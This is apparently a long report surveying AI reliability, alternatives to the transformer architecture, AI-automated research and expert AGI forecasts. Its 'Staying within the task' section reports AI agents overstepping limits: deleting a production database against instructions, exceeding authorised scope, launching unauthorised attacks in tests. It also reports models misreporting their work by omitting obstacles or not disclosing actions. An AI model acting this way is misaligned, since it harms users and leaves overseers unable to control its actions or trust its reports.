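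These launch scores predate the models of 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis has since revised the test to version 1.1, so newer scores may not be directly comparable. The questions are also deliberately hard, and the models can't search for answers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found at least one error in 6.2% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to ordinary ChatGPT requests with search on, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Other AI models checked the responses, so both figures could be somewhat off.

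### Staying within the task

An agent can also do things that its user has not authorised. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model sometimes went beyond its authorised scope and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

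OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These omissions matter to anyone who relies on an agent's own report to decide what to check. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved model.

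How well agents stay within their permitted limits also varies from test to test. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI designed a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the permitted target. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint says the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. A company therefore can't assume that an agent with a perfect result in one setting will respect limits in another.

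### Architecture, or training and checks?

Models may be unreliable because of the transformer itself, for example through the accumulating errors in attention that Raju and Netrapalli describe. Alternatively, the cause may be that developers have mostly rewarded models for right answers, with little penalty for guessing or for succeeding only some of the time, and that companies then use the models with too few checks. If the transformer is the cause, better training and software can't reduce errors below a certain level, whereas errors caused by training and use should fall when developers work on them directly.

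The easiest way to tell whether a failure comes from a model's lack of ability or from how people use it is to keep the model's weights fixed and change how people use it. Patwardhan and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which had been leaving black squares in more than half of its PDF files. They told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares disappeared, so the model had already been able to find the fault. Better prompting, together with some changes to the scaffold, also raised its results against human experts. However, the share of its slide files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, and the experiment doesn't show what caused the remaining errors.

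Developers can also change the training and keep the architecture. This seems to work for some kinds of unreliability, because newer models break fewer rules and have better-calibrated confidence, even though the leading ones are still mostly transformers. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for these improvements deliberately, but can't confirm it because the companies keep their methods private. The AA-Omniscience results also point to training as a cause of hallucination. If the architecture fixed how often a model guesses, GPT-5 and Grok 4 would probably not differ so much, given their equal knowledge, though they may differ in other, undisclosed ways.

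The lack of improvement in consistency is harder to explain. Rabanser and colleagues say consistency could be difficult to train, or developers may not have tried. Some of the variation comes from the computers that run the model. Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences and the way a server groups requests can change which token the model produces. But a rounding difference matters only if two tokens were almost equally likely, and it ruins a task only if the agent doesn't recover. Developers could train agents to recover, or add a check that catches the mistake.

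A direct test would be to train a model with a reward only when all of several attempts at a task succeed, then measure whether pass^k rises by more than the gain in average accuracy would predict. If consistency stayed flat despite a lot of such training, the case for a limit in the architecture would be stronger. It would be stronger still if a different kind of network, trained on the same data to the same average accuracy, failed less erratically. Earlier work found that different architectures with equal loss on the same data reach similar average scores, but similar averages can hide large differences in how often a system succeeds on every attempt.

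## Alternatives to the transformer

A different architecture could match the transformer's results with less computing power, or it could do something that transformers can't. The last big change of architecture in language modelling, from LSTMs to transformers, shows how much computing power such a change can save. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that stores information about the text it has read in an internal state of fixed size.

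### How much past progress came from architecture

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 of it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. By extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimated that LSTMs would need about 77 times as much compute as transformers at the compute levels of 2017, and 352 times as much at those of 2023.

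They then compared the move to transformers with other improvements. Splitting compute evenly between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, gave another factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels, and the remaining changes in the comparison gave about 2.6 together. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms, and the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the total. Later refinements to the transformer, such as better ways of encoding position, hardly changed the slope of its curve.

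The 352 figure is extrapolated from very small models; the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the method extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with more tuning. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to published results and credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold gain, or 20% of nine years' progress. Both studies find a large gain from one change, but their estimates differ widely.

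If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what forecasters count as steady algorithmic progress comes from running an old invention, the transformer, at larger scale. The efficiency of transformers seems to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not when measured against an ordinary transformer. This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that the yearly gains come largely from many small changes. It also means that algorithmic progress might slow if spending on compute stopped growing.

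Better data explains much of the recent improvement. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined published transformer recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from those years. The newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. These runs used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla, though, and the article notes that many changes to models matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Other changes did not affect the architecture. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them through later training.

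### A memory that doesn't grow

Most of the alternatives now in use address the cost of long inputs. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every token it has read. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one layer that attends to the whole text would need 512 MiB of memory for an input of about 32,000 tokens. A linear-attention layer stores a single matrix S instead and updates it at each token:

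Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The layer's output is Sₜqₜ, where q, k and v are the query, key and value, as in ordinary attention. If the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with it. But keys with 96 entries allow only 96 perpendicular directions. Beyond 96 items, new keys overlap with old ones, and a query returns a mixture of stored values. An LSTM's state has a similar limit, but a linear layer is much faster to train because its updates can run in parallel.

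State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, use a related rule:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here h is the state, x is the input, A determines how much of the old state is kept and B determines what the layer adds. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that the common versions of such a layer, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. On the usual assumptions, they therefore have the same serial limit as transformers and can't follow a long list of swaps, even though they carry their state forward from token to token.

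The reason is that A in these models either stays the same for every token or only rescales each entry of the state separately. Applying a thousand rescalings means multiplying a thousand numbers, which a threshold circuit can do at constant depth. Swapping two objects requires mixing entries, and the result of several swaps depends on their order. In the experiments, transformers and two state-space models did not learn to combine long lists of rearrangements with a fixed number of layers. A simple recurrent network learned to do it with one layer, and so did a state-space model whose A could mix entries in a way that depended on the input.

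A newer design called Gated DeltaNet can make such updates. In one version, it multiplies its memory at each step by

αₜ(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

where α and β are between 0 and 1, I is the identity matrix and k has length one. Suppose α and β are almost 1 and k is (1, −1)/√2. The matrix is then almost

[0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges two columns of the memory. The layer can therefore carry out each swap as it reads it, however long the list is. Without the factor of 2, the multiplication can shrink part of the memory but can't reverse it.

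Mamba's developers have taken a similar approach. *Mamba-3* (2026) uses complex numbers to rotate parts of the model's state, which lets it track things that repeat in a cycle. But separate rotations give the same result in any order. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) added reflections like the one above, and the model became better at following a hidden object through a shell game. A transformer can already solve the swap problem by writing out steps, so the practical benefit of these designs would be using fewer tokens.

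### What controlled comparisons show

Many recent designs are hybrids, which use full attention in some layers and a recurrent method in the others. The best large comparison with a transformer is Merrill, Li and colleagues' *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, using a recipe close to Olmo 3's. The hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent method, in the three-quarters of layers where Olmo 3 uses attention limited to the previous few thousand tokens.

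| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens needed to match Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 100% | 51% |
| Score on MMLU Pro, a harder version, before long-context training | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Long-context test RULER, at 64K tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, after training on long reasoning | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| AIME 2025, final version that answers directly | 20.4 | 10.2 |

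The hybrid learned more from each token, and each of its Gated DeltaNet layers needs only about 1 MiB of memory, however long the input is. A different method for handling long inputs raised its RULER score further, to 85.0. However, it did worse on extended mathematical reasoning after the later stages of training. The team had reused training data designed for Olmo 3, and the hybrid was unusually sensitive to rounding in the software that ran it, so better tools and data might close the gap. It is still uncertain whether an advantage in pretraining will carry over to a reasoning model.

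To estimate how the advantage changes with size, the team fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling formula to transformers and hybrids with up to about a billion parameters. With the exponents held at 0.22, the coefficient B, which governs the loss from limited data, was 94.9 for transformers and 83.7 for hybrids. Because the data term falls slowly as tokens are added, a transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as many tokens to match the hybrid's data term. The exponents did not clearly differ between the two, which suggests a roughly constant saving, whereas the LSTM comparison suggested one that grows without limit.

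The researchers suggest that hybrids learn faster because they can represent more kinds of computation. In their theoretical model, text contains many small tasks. A network learns a task from fewer examples if it can express the task compactly; otherwise it has to memorise common cases. But in their own experiments, Gated DeltaNet without the factor of 2, which theorists believe can express less, scaled about as well as the version with it. The hybrid's advantage may therefore come partly from something else, such as more stable training.

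Allen-Zhu (*Physics of Language Models*, 2026) found a simpler possible explanation from 64 training runs at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, with the learning rate tuned for every model. Many recurrent designs include a small component that mixes each token with its nearest neighbours. Allen-Zhu gave all the models an improved version, a "Canon layer", which adds a weighted sum of the current token and the three before it. The simplest linear-attention model then matched Gated DeltaNet. Transformers also improved, and at 8 billion parameters they needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score. Much of the benefit of a complicated design may therefore come from a small component that any network can use.

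In the same runs, models without any full attention matched or beat the transformers' average benchmark scores but couldn't reliably find a person's birth year in a text of only 500 tokens. This qualifies the earlier finding that different architectures with equal loss do about equally well, because the usual tests may miss an ability that one of them lacks. No model reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about someone born in the same year as someone else, though the 8-billion-parameter transformers did somewhat better when the text was very short. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, so at least part of this failure may come from the data.

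Hybrids keep some full attention mainly to avoid the retrieval problem. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that their linear layers help to form the query, while their full-attention layers look up the answer. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that extra linear layers can't always replace full attention. On a task that chains several functions together, even exponentially more linear layers bring little gain.

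### Which alternatives are already in use

Some released models are already hybrids. The *Olmo Hybrid* paper lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron 3 Nano among them. Kimi Linear uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and Nemotron 3 Nano in about 15%. But *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, says linear attention has seen limited use in products because it is weak at picking out exact tokens. Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers, scored 4.7 on RULER at 32K tokens, while Olmo Hybrid scored 86.4 with about the same number of parameters and training tokens, though the two models were trained on different data.

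No sharp line separates transformers from their alternatives. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how developers can convert a trained transformer by choosing which layers keep full attention and retraining the model to recover lost performance. A 32-layer model could keep full attention in all 32 layers, in eight or in none. Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models, outsiders can't tell how many layers in those models use full attention. Anyone who forecasts what "transformers" can do therefore needs to say how much full attention a model must keep to count as one.

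Developers also change several things at once. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) started from the hybrid design of Qwen3-Next and introduced new data, architecture and training settings one at a time, training each version on 2 trillion tokens. The new data alone improved all 13 reported measures. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have credited the architecture with that gain.

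### More steps without more words

Looped models run the same layers repeatedly before producing each token, which gives them more serial steps without a chain of thought. Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, considers chain of thought a patch for the transformer's shortage of depth, according to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Writing out every step makes difficult questions slow and expensive to answer. Looping avoids the extra text, but it also removes a written record that people could inspect.

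Small recursive models have produced surprising results on ARC-AGI-1. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, with only 27 million parameters, solved 32% of the test's semi-private puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. Its designers credited two linked modules, one fast and one slow, modelled on the brain. ARC Prize replaced the modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size and got nearly the same performance. The repeated revision and training on varied versions of the example grids from the test puzzles mattered much more. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung later did better with a single network of 7 million parameters.

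These ablations suggest that the gains come more from extra serial steps than from a new kind of network. They also show how narrow the models are. The models learn a separate code for each puzzle during training, while a language model can attempt a puzzle it has never seen. The recursive models' scores don't show that a larger one would do as well as a language model across ordinary work.

### Memory that learns

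In a sense, a Gated DeltaNet layer learns as it reads. Suppose its memory S should return the value v for the key k. The squared error is ½‖Sk − v‖², and one step of gradient descent with step size β changes the memory to

S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

Apart from its gradual forgetting, the basic Gated DeltaNet update removes part of what the memory currently returns for a key k and writes the new value in its place. Training a network's weights uses the same principle. But this memory is small and normally starts empty in the next conversation, so it doesn't give a model the lasting skill that Dwarkesh Patel found missing.

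Lin and colleagues' memory design comes closer because its changes last. But they tested it on facts, whereas an employee also learns skills and habits. A convincing comparison would give this design and a frozen model with good notes the same compute, feedback and months of work. If the frozen model did as well, continual learning would not require a new architecture.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI and once expected it to lead to AGI, now thinks that learning after release is the main missing ability. He and Anil founded Core Automation to build this ability into the architecture. Tworek wants a model to learn during training how to learn after release, including which experiences to keep. The founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer entirely. In the interview 机器之心 reports, they describe what a new system should do but don't present a tested design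 that others could compare with existing models.

### Prediction for planning

LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is meant to help with planning. A model that predicts every pixel of a video has to spend effort on details such as moving leaves, most of which don't affect what a robot should do. A JEPA turns each image into a more abstract description and predicts the next description instead. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version for video, can plan by choosing actions a₁ to aₙ that minimise

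‖P(z, a₁, …, aₙ) − g‖

Here z describes the current scene, g describes a picture of the goal, and P predicts the description of the scene after the actions. To pick up a cup, the program predicts the results of many short movements, carries out the start of the best one, and repeats the process with a new view of the scene.

According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, a robot that used V-JEPA 2 could move unfamiliar objects on command. This is evidence that prediction in an abstract space can support physical planning. We can't infer much from it about whether the method could plan a product launch, because a picture can't fully specify the goal and nobody can simulate the results in a few seconds. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so its success would be stronger evidence against next-token prediction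 than against attention.

LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, aims to extend such world models to more general planning. The robot result comes from his earlier work at Meta, and the company has yet to show that the approach works on the longer tasks it is meant for. The publication Transformer reports that most other new laboratories are pursuing world models or reinforcement learning, and that at least one won't say what it is doing. The funding for this research shows that some investors doubt current methods will be enough, but it isn't evidence that a replacement works.

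### Language models with provers and search

Another approach keeps the language model but uses a separate program for exact reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained a model to write proofs in Lean, searched through possible steps and used Lean to reject invalid ones. In 2024 it helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kambhampati's arrangement of a planner and a checker works similarly.

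Pairing a model with a prover addresses reliability more directly than a new kind of attention would, but only for problems that someone can state formally. A fair comparison would give a model without the prover the same amount of compute to use on extra attempts.

### Whether AI could find its own successor

Even if current methods can't reach human-level performance, they might help researchers find methods that can. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and that he would use AI to help look for it. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But Altman could be right even if scaling still works, since a better architecture could also reach sooner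 and more cheaply what transformers would eventually reach.

AI companies report fast progress in automating their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Neither company's report shows how much sooner it reaches important results.

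In a less encouraging outside test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models may do better, but these cases illustrate the difference between running experiments and interpreting them.

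METR (2026) compared the value for money of people and agents, using a public contest in which people compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary agent runs, METR estimated that people become better value than agents at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. Agents may therefore be good value for finding a few easy improvements, but people were better value for a longer effort.

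Agents can also search for new architectures on small problems. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designed networks for six tasks. On five of them, searching for new designs improved the results far more than keeping the first design and letting the model adjust only the training recipe for 160 trials. On the sixth, a language task, the search cut the error in its quick trials from 9.98% to 5.98%, but no later design beat the first in the final test.

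Researchers looking for the transformer's successor would face a much larger version of that problem. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest at small scale and grew with compute. A design that would win at the largest scale could therefore look mediocre, or even worse than existing ones, in a small trial. Even thousands of automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips to run larger tests. Epoch AI thinks this might slow rapid self-improvement, but that automated researchers might find ways around it.

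Sceptics also make a more basic objection, that systems trained on existing ideas can't make the conceptual leap to a new paradigm. Yet the transformer was partly a recombination. Researchers were already using attention inside recurrent translation models, and "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) removed the recurrence and built the network around attention. An AI system could plausibly propose a change like that, because it involves known parts and can be tested. It may be harder for an AI system to see that a whole field is measuring the wrong thing. Allen-Zhu's retrieval test, for instance, exposed a weakness that the standard benchmarks had missed, and an agent told to raise those benchmark scores would have had no reason to look for it.

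## What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask when AGI will arrive, and few ask whether current methods could produce it. The best-known exception is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran for a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed, according to a passage of the report quoted in Machine Learning Times. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research.

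The 76% may represent far fewer than 361 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the ones on AI with a physical body. If half answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 180 people. Respondents with strong views on AGI may also have been the most likely to answer them.

### What "current approaches" covers

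Someone who took "scaling up" to mean larger pretraining runs could answer "very unlikely" and still expect reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and better tools to lead to AGI. The same answer would be a much stronger claim from someone who counted all of those as current approaches. Even that person might expect the same methods to succeed with many small improvements, because "scaling up" normally means using more of what already exists.

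The researchers had reasoning models in mind when they wrote the report, since its chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, they thought that AI systems still struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for events. Their views don't show how the survey's respondents understood "current AI approaches". The survey question covered all such approaches, so The Decoder's headline, which mentions only language models, is narrower than the question.

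AAAI also asked what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. It is unclear how they measured that share, since a language model that solves a problem by writing and running a program could count as mostly symbolic or hardly symbolic at all.

In October 2026, a newer survey by the publication Cybernews offered clearer options to 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's Romanian press report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they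 might be. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the wording differs from AAAI's, so the two surveys can't show whether opinion has changed.

The Cybernews answers show that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. About 68 of the 103 researchers said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or think it has already happened.

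### Dates and the definitions behind them

Four groups have published widely cited forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute's latest AGI results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a research group, surveyed volunteers in 2025 and reports their predictions in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

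| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
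| The institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same, with the same assumption | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" passes a set of capability tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" passes a harder set, which includes robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project's volunteers, 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

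None of these questions specifies a method for building the system. A median of 2042 therefore includes the chance that researchers invent something better than the transformer by then, so it isn't a forecast that current methods will succeed. Only the AAAI and Cybernews surveys included questions about methods, and neither named the transformer.

Differences in definition also don't explain all of the spread. The volunteers' definition covers only cognitive tasks, so their date should be earlier than the one AI Impacts' researchers gave for every task. But the Forecasting Research Institute's definition also excludes jobs that are mainly physical, and its experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' researchers, so the groups must also disagree about the pace of progress.

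The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so forecasts without that assumption would be even later. Its experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. A forecaster who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach even odds some years later.

When a question asks forecasters what share of a panel will agree that an event has happened, an answer of 70% does not mean a 70% chance of the event. A forecaster who is certain that it will happen might still expect only 70% of the panel to recognise it. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of an error involving this kind of question.

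AI Impacts has the longest survey record. According to Portfolio, its respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round, in 2024. The forecast horizon therefore fell from 45 years to 18. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, when they were 21 months old and predated every model released in 2025 and 2026.

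Answers to the AI Impacts survey depend on how the question is framed. The survey asks some people for the year in which the chance reaches a given level, such as 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both, but Sarma and colleagues say that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That effect is larger than the five-year change between the last two rounds, but it can't explain a trend across rounds that used the same mix of questions.

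### The reasons people give

In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of progress toward AGI that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. His main technical argument is that better pretraining makes the later stages of training easier, because a more capable starting model makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas and so learns faster. In September, he hinted that GPT-6 Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

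Brockman also said that new releases had taken AI from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, but he gave no measurement to support this. The best model scored only 19.3% on GDPx, a set of professional tasks, though SemiAnalysis chose those tasks to be hard.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has gone further and said that AGI already exists, though he was thinking of an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so under AI Impacts' definition his view would be that AGI has not arrived.

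Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies more on AI's contribution to research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, current methods could help people find whatever those methods lack. He also told Dwarkesh Patel that he doubts the need to learn on the job is a barrier.

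Sam Altman's position has changed, at least in emphasis. He claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and 14 months later he was betting on a better architecture. Marcus contrasts the two positions, though Altman could believe both.

In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, Gary Marcus made the case against today's AI methods reaching human-level general performance. He argued that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law for chip density, and that such trends can end. His examples were Meta's Llama 4, which he said "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which he had predicted would disappoint. He also argued, as he had in 1998, that neural networks often fail on problems unlike those in their training. He added that the mind has several parts that work in different ways, whereas an LLM relies on one. He prefers hybrid systems, or specialised ones such as AlphaFold 3,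 which predicts the structure of molecules.

Many people shared Marcus's disappointment with GPT-5, but Epoch's index rose about as fast after the model's release as before it. This is evidence against the view that AI progress had stalled. Marcus's narrower claim about scaling could still be right, because much of the gain may have come from reinforcement learning and better scaffolds.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has praised Marcus for his argument about "the limitations of LLMs". Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods which exploit more computing power eventually work best. A person can believe that and still think LLMs are the wrong way to use computing power, so the praise need not be a reversal, as R&D World presents it.

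Yann LeCun still rejects LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence, calling them "not a viable path" in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He is building world models instead. Marcus also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever among those who have lost faith in scaling, but he quotes neither. Sutskever's 2024 remark to Reuters about a plateau concerned only pretraining, and he made it two months after the first reasoning models came out.

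On a podcast in 2024, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but Chollet made it long before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, so it can't show what he thinks of them. *ARC-AGI-3*, his foundation's 2026 paper, is a more recent guide to his views, and it still puts human-like adaptation well beyond machines.

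### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Most of these people have money or reputation at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic raise capital on the expectation that their methods will keep improving. LeCun's company needs investors to believe a different approach will win, and Marcus has argued against relying on neural networks alone for decades. Academics also have an interest, because their research would matter more if AGI needed new ideas instead of bigger machines. AAAI notes that scale and cost keep the development of leading models out of universities.

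O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, warn against relying on assessments by people with political or financial stakes. They also object to treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, which they say AI Impacts did in 2023. Training a network and forecasting are different skills, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the superforecasters' median date was only three years earlier than the experts'.

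Surveys may also reach the wrong mix of people. For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. That rate is normal for the field; O'Donovan and colleagues got 7.6% in their survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to the 2023 round at similar rates, but those who replied may still have held different opinions from those who didn't. AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

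Including more of them would probably have moved the date earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which may justify their confidence, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. Inside knowledge can't fully explain the disagreement, because according to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training in the same organisation often look at the same data and reach very different conclusions.

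### How earlier forecasts have turned out

No AGI forecast has been settled in a way that everyone accepts, so nobody knows which groups forecast AGI well. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers have been too slow to expect progress, because their forecasts moved to earlier dates in all three revisions since 2016. Forecasters who have taken account of all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But there have been only three revisions, and each round surveyed a different group of people.

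Forecasts of benchmark results can be checked much sooner than forecasts of human-level AI. In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI Futures Project's volunteers did better on benchmarks, where their median forecasts for 2025 were about right. Their median forecasts were too low for AI companies' revenue and too high for public attention to AI.

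AI researchers have also been too optimistic. AAAI says the field went through several "winters", periods when interest and confidence collapsed, because researchers had made promises they could not keep.

Extrapolating from past results works badly when a new technique changes what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Models improved sharply at this task once people prompted them to work step by step, and extrapolating from their earlier results would not have predicted the improvement.

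Even an accurate benchmark forecast is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Two people could both have predicted GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score correctly, yet one might expect AGI in 2030 and the other in 2050. They disagree about whether a system that can do research mathematics could also learn an office job. Their forecasts would differ only on tests of whether AI can learn that kind of job, and few forecasting questions cover such tests.

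## Economic models of partial and full automation

Whether an AI can learn an office job affects the economy through the tasks it would take over. Economists who model this ask which tasks the AI can do, at what cost, and how much the tasks people still do limit total output. They don't need to decide whether the AI is intelligent.

### Acemoglu's estimate

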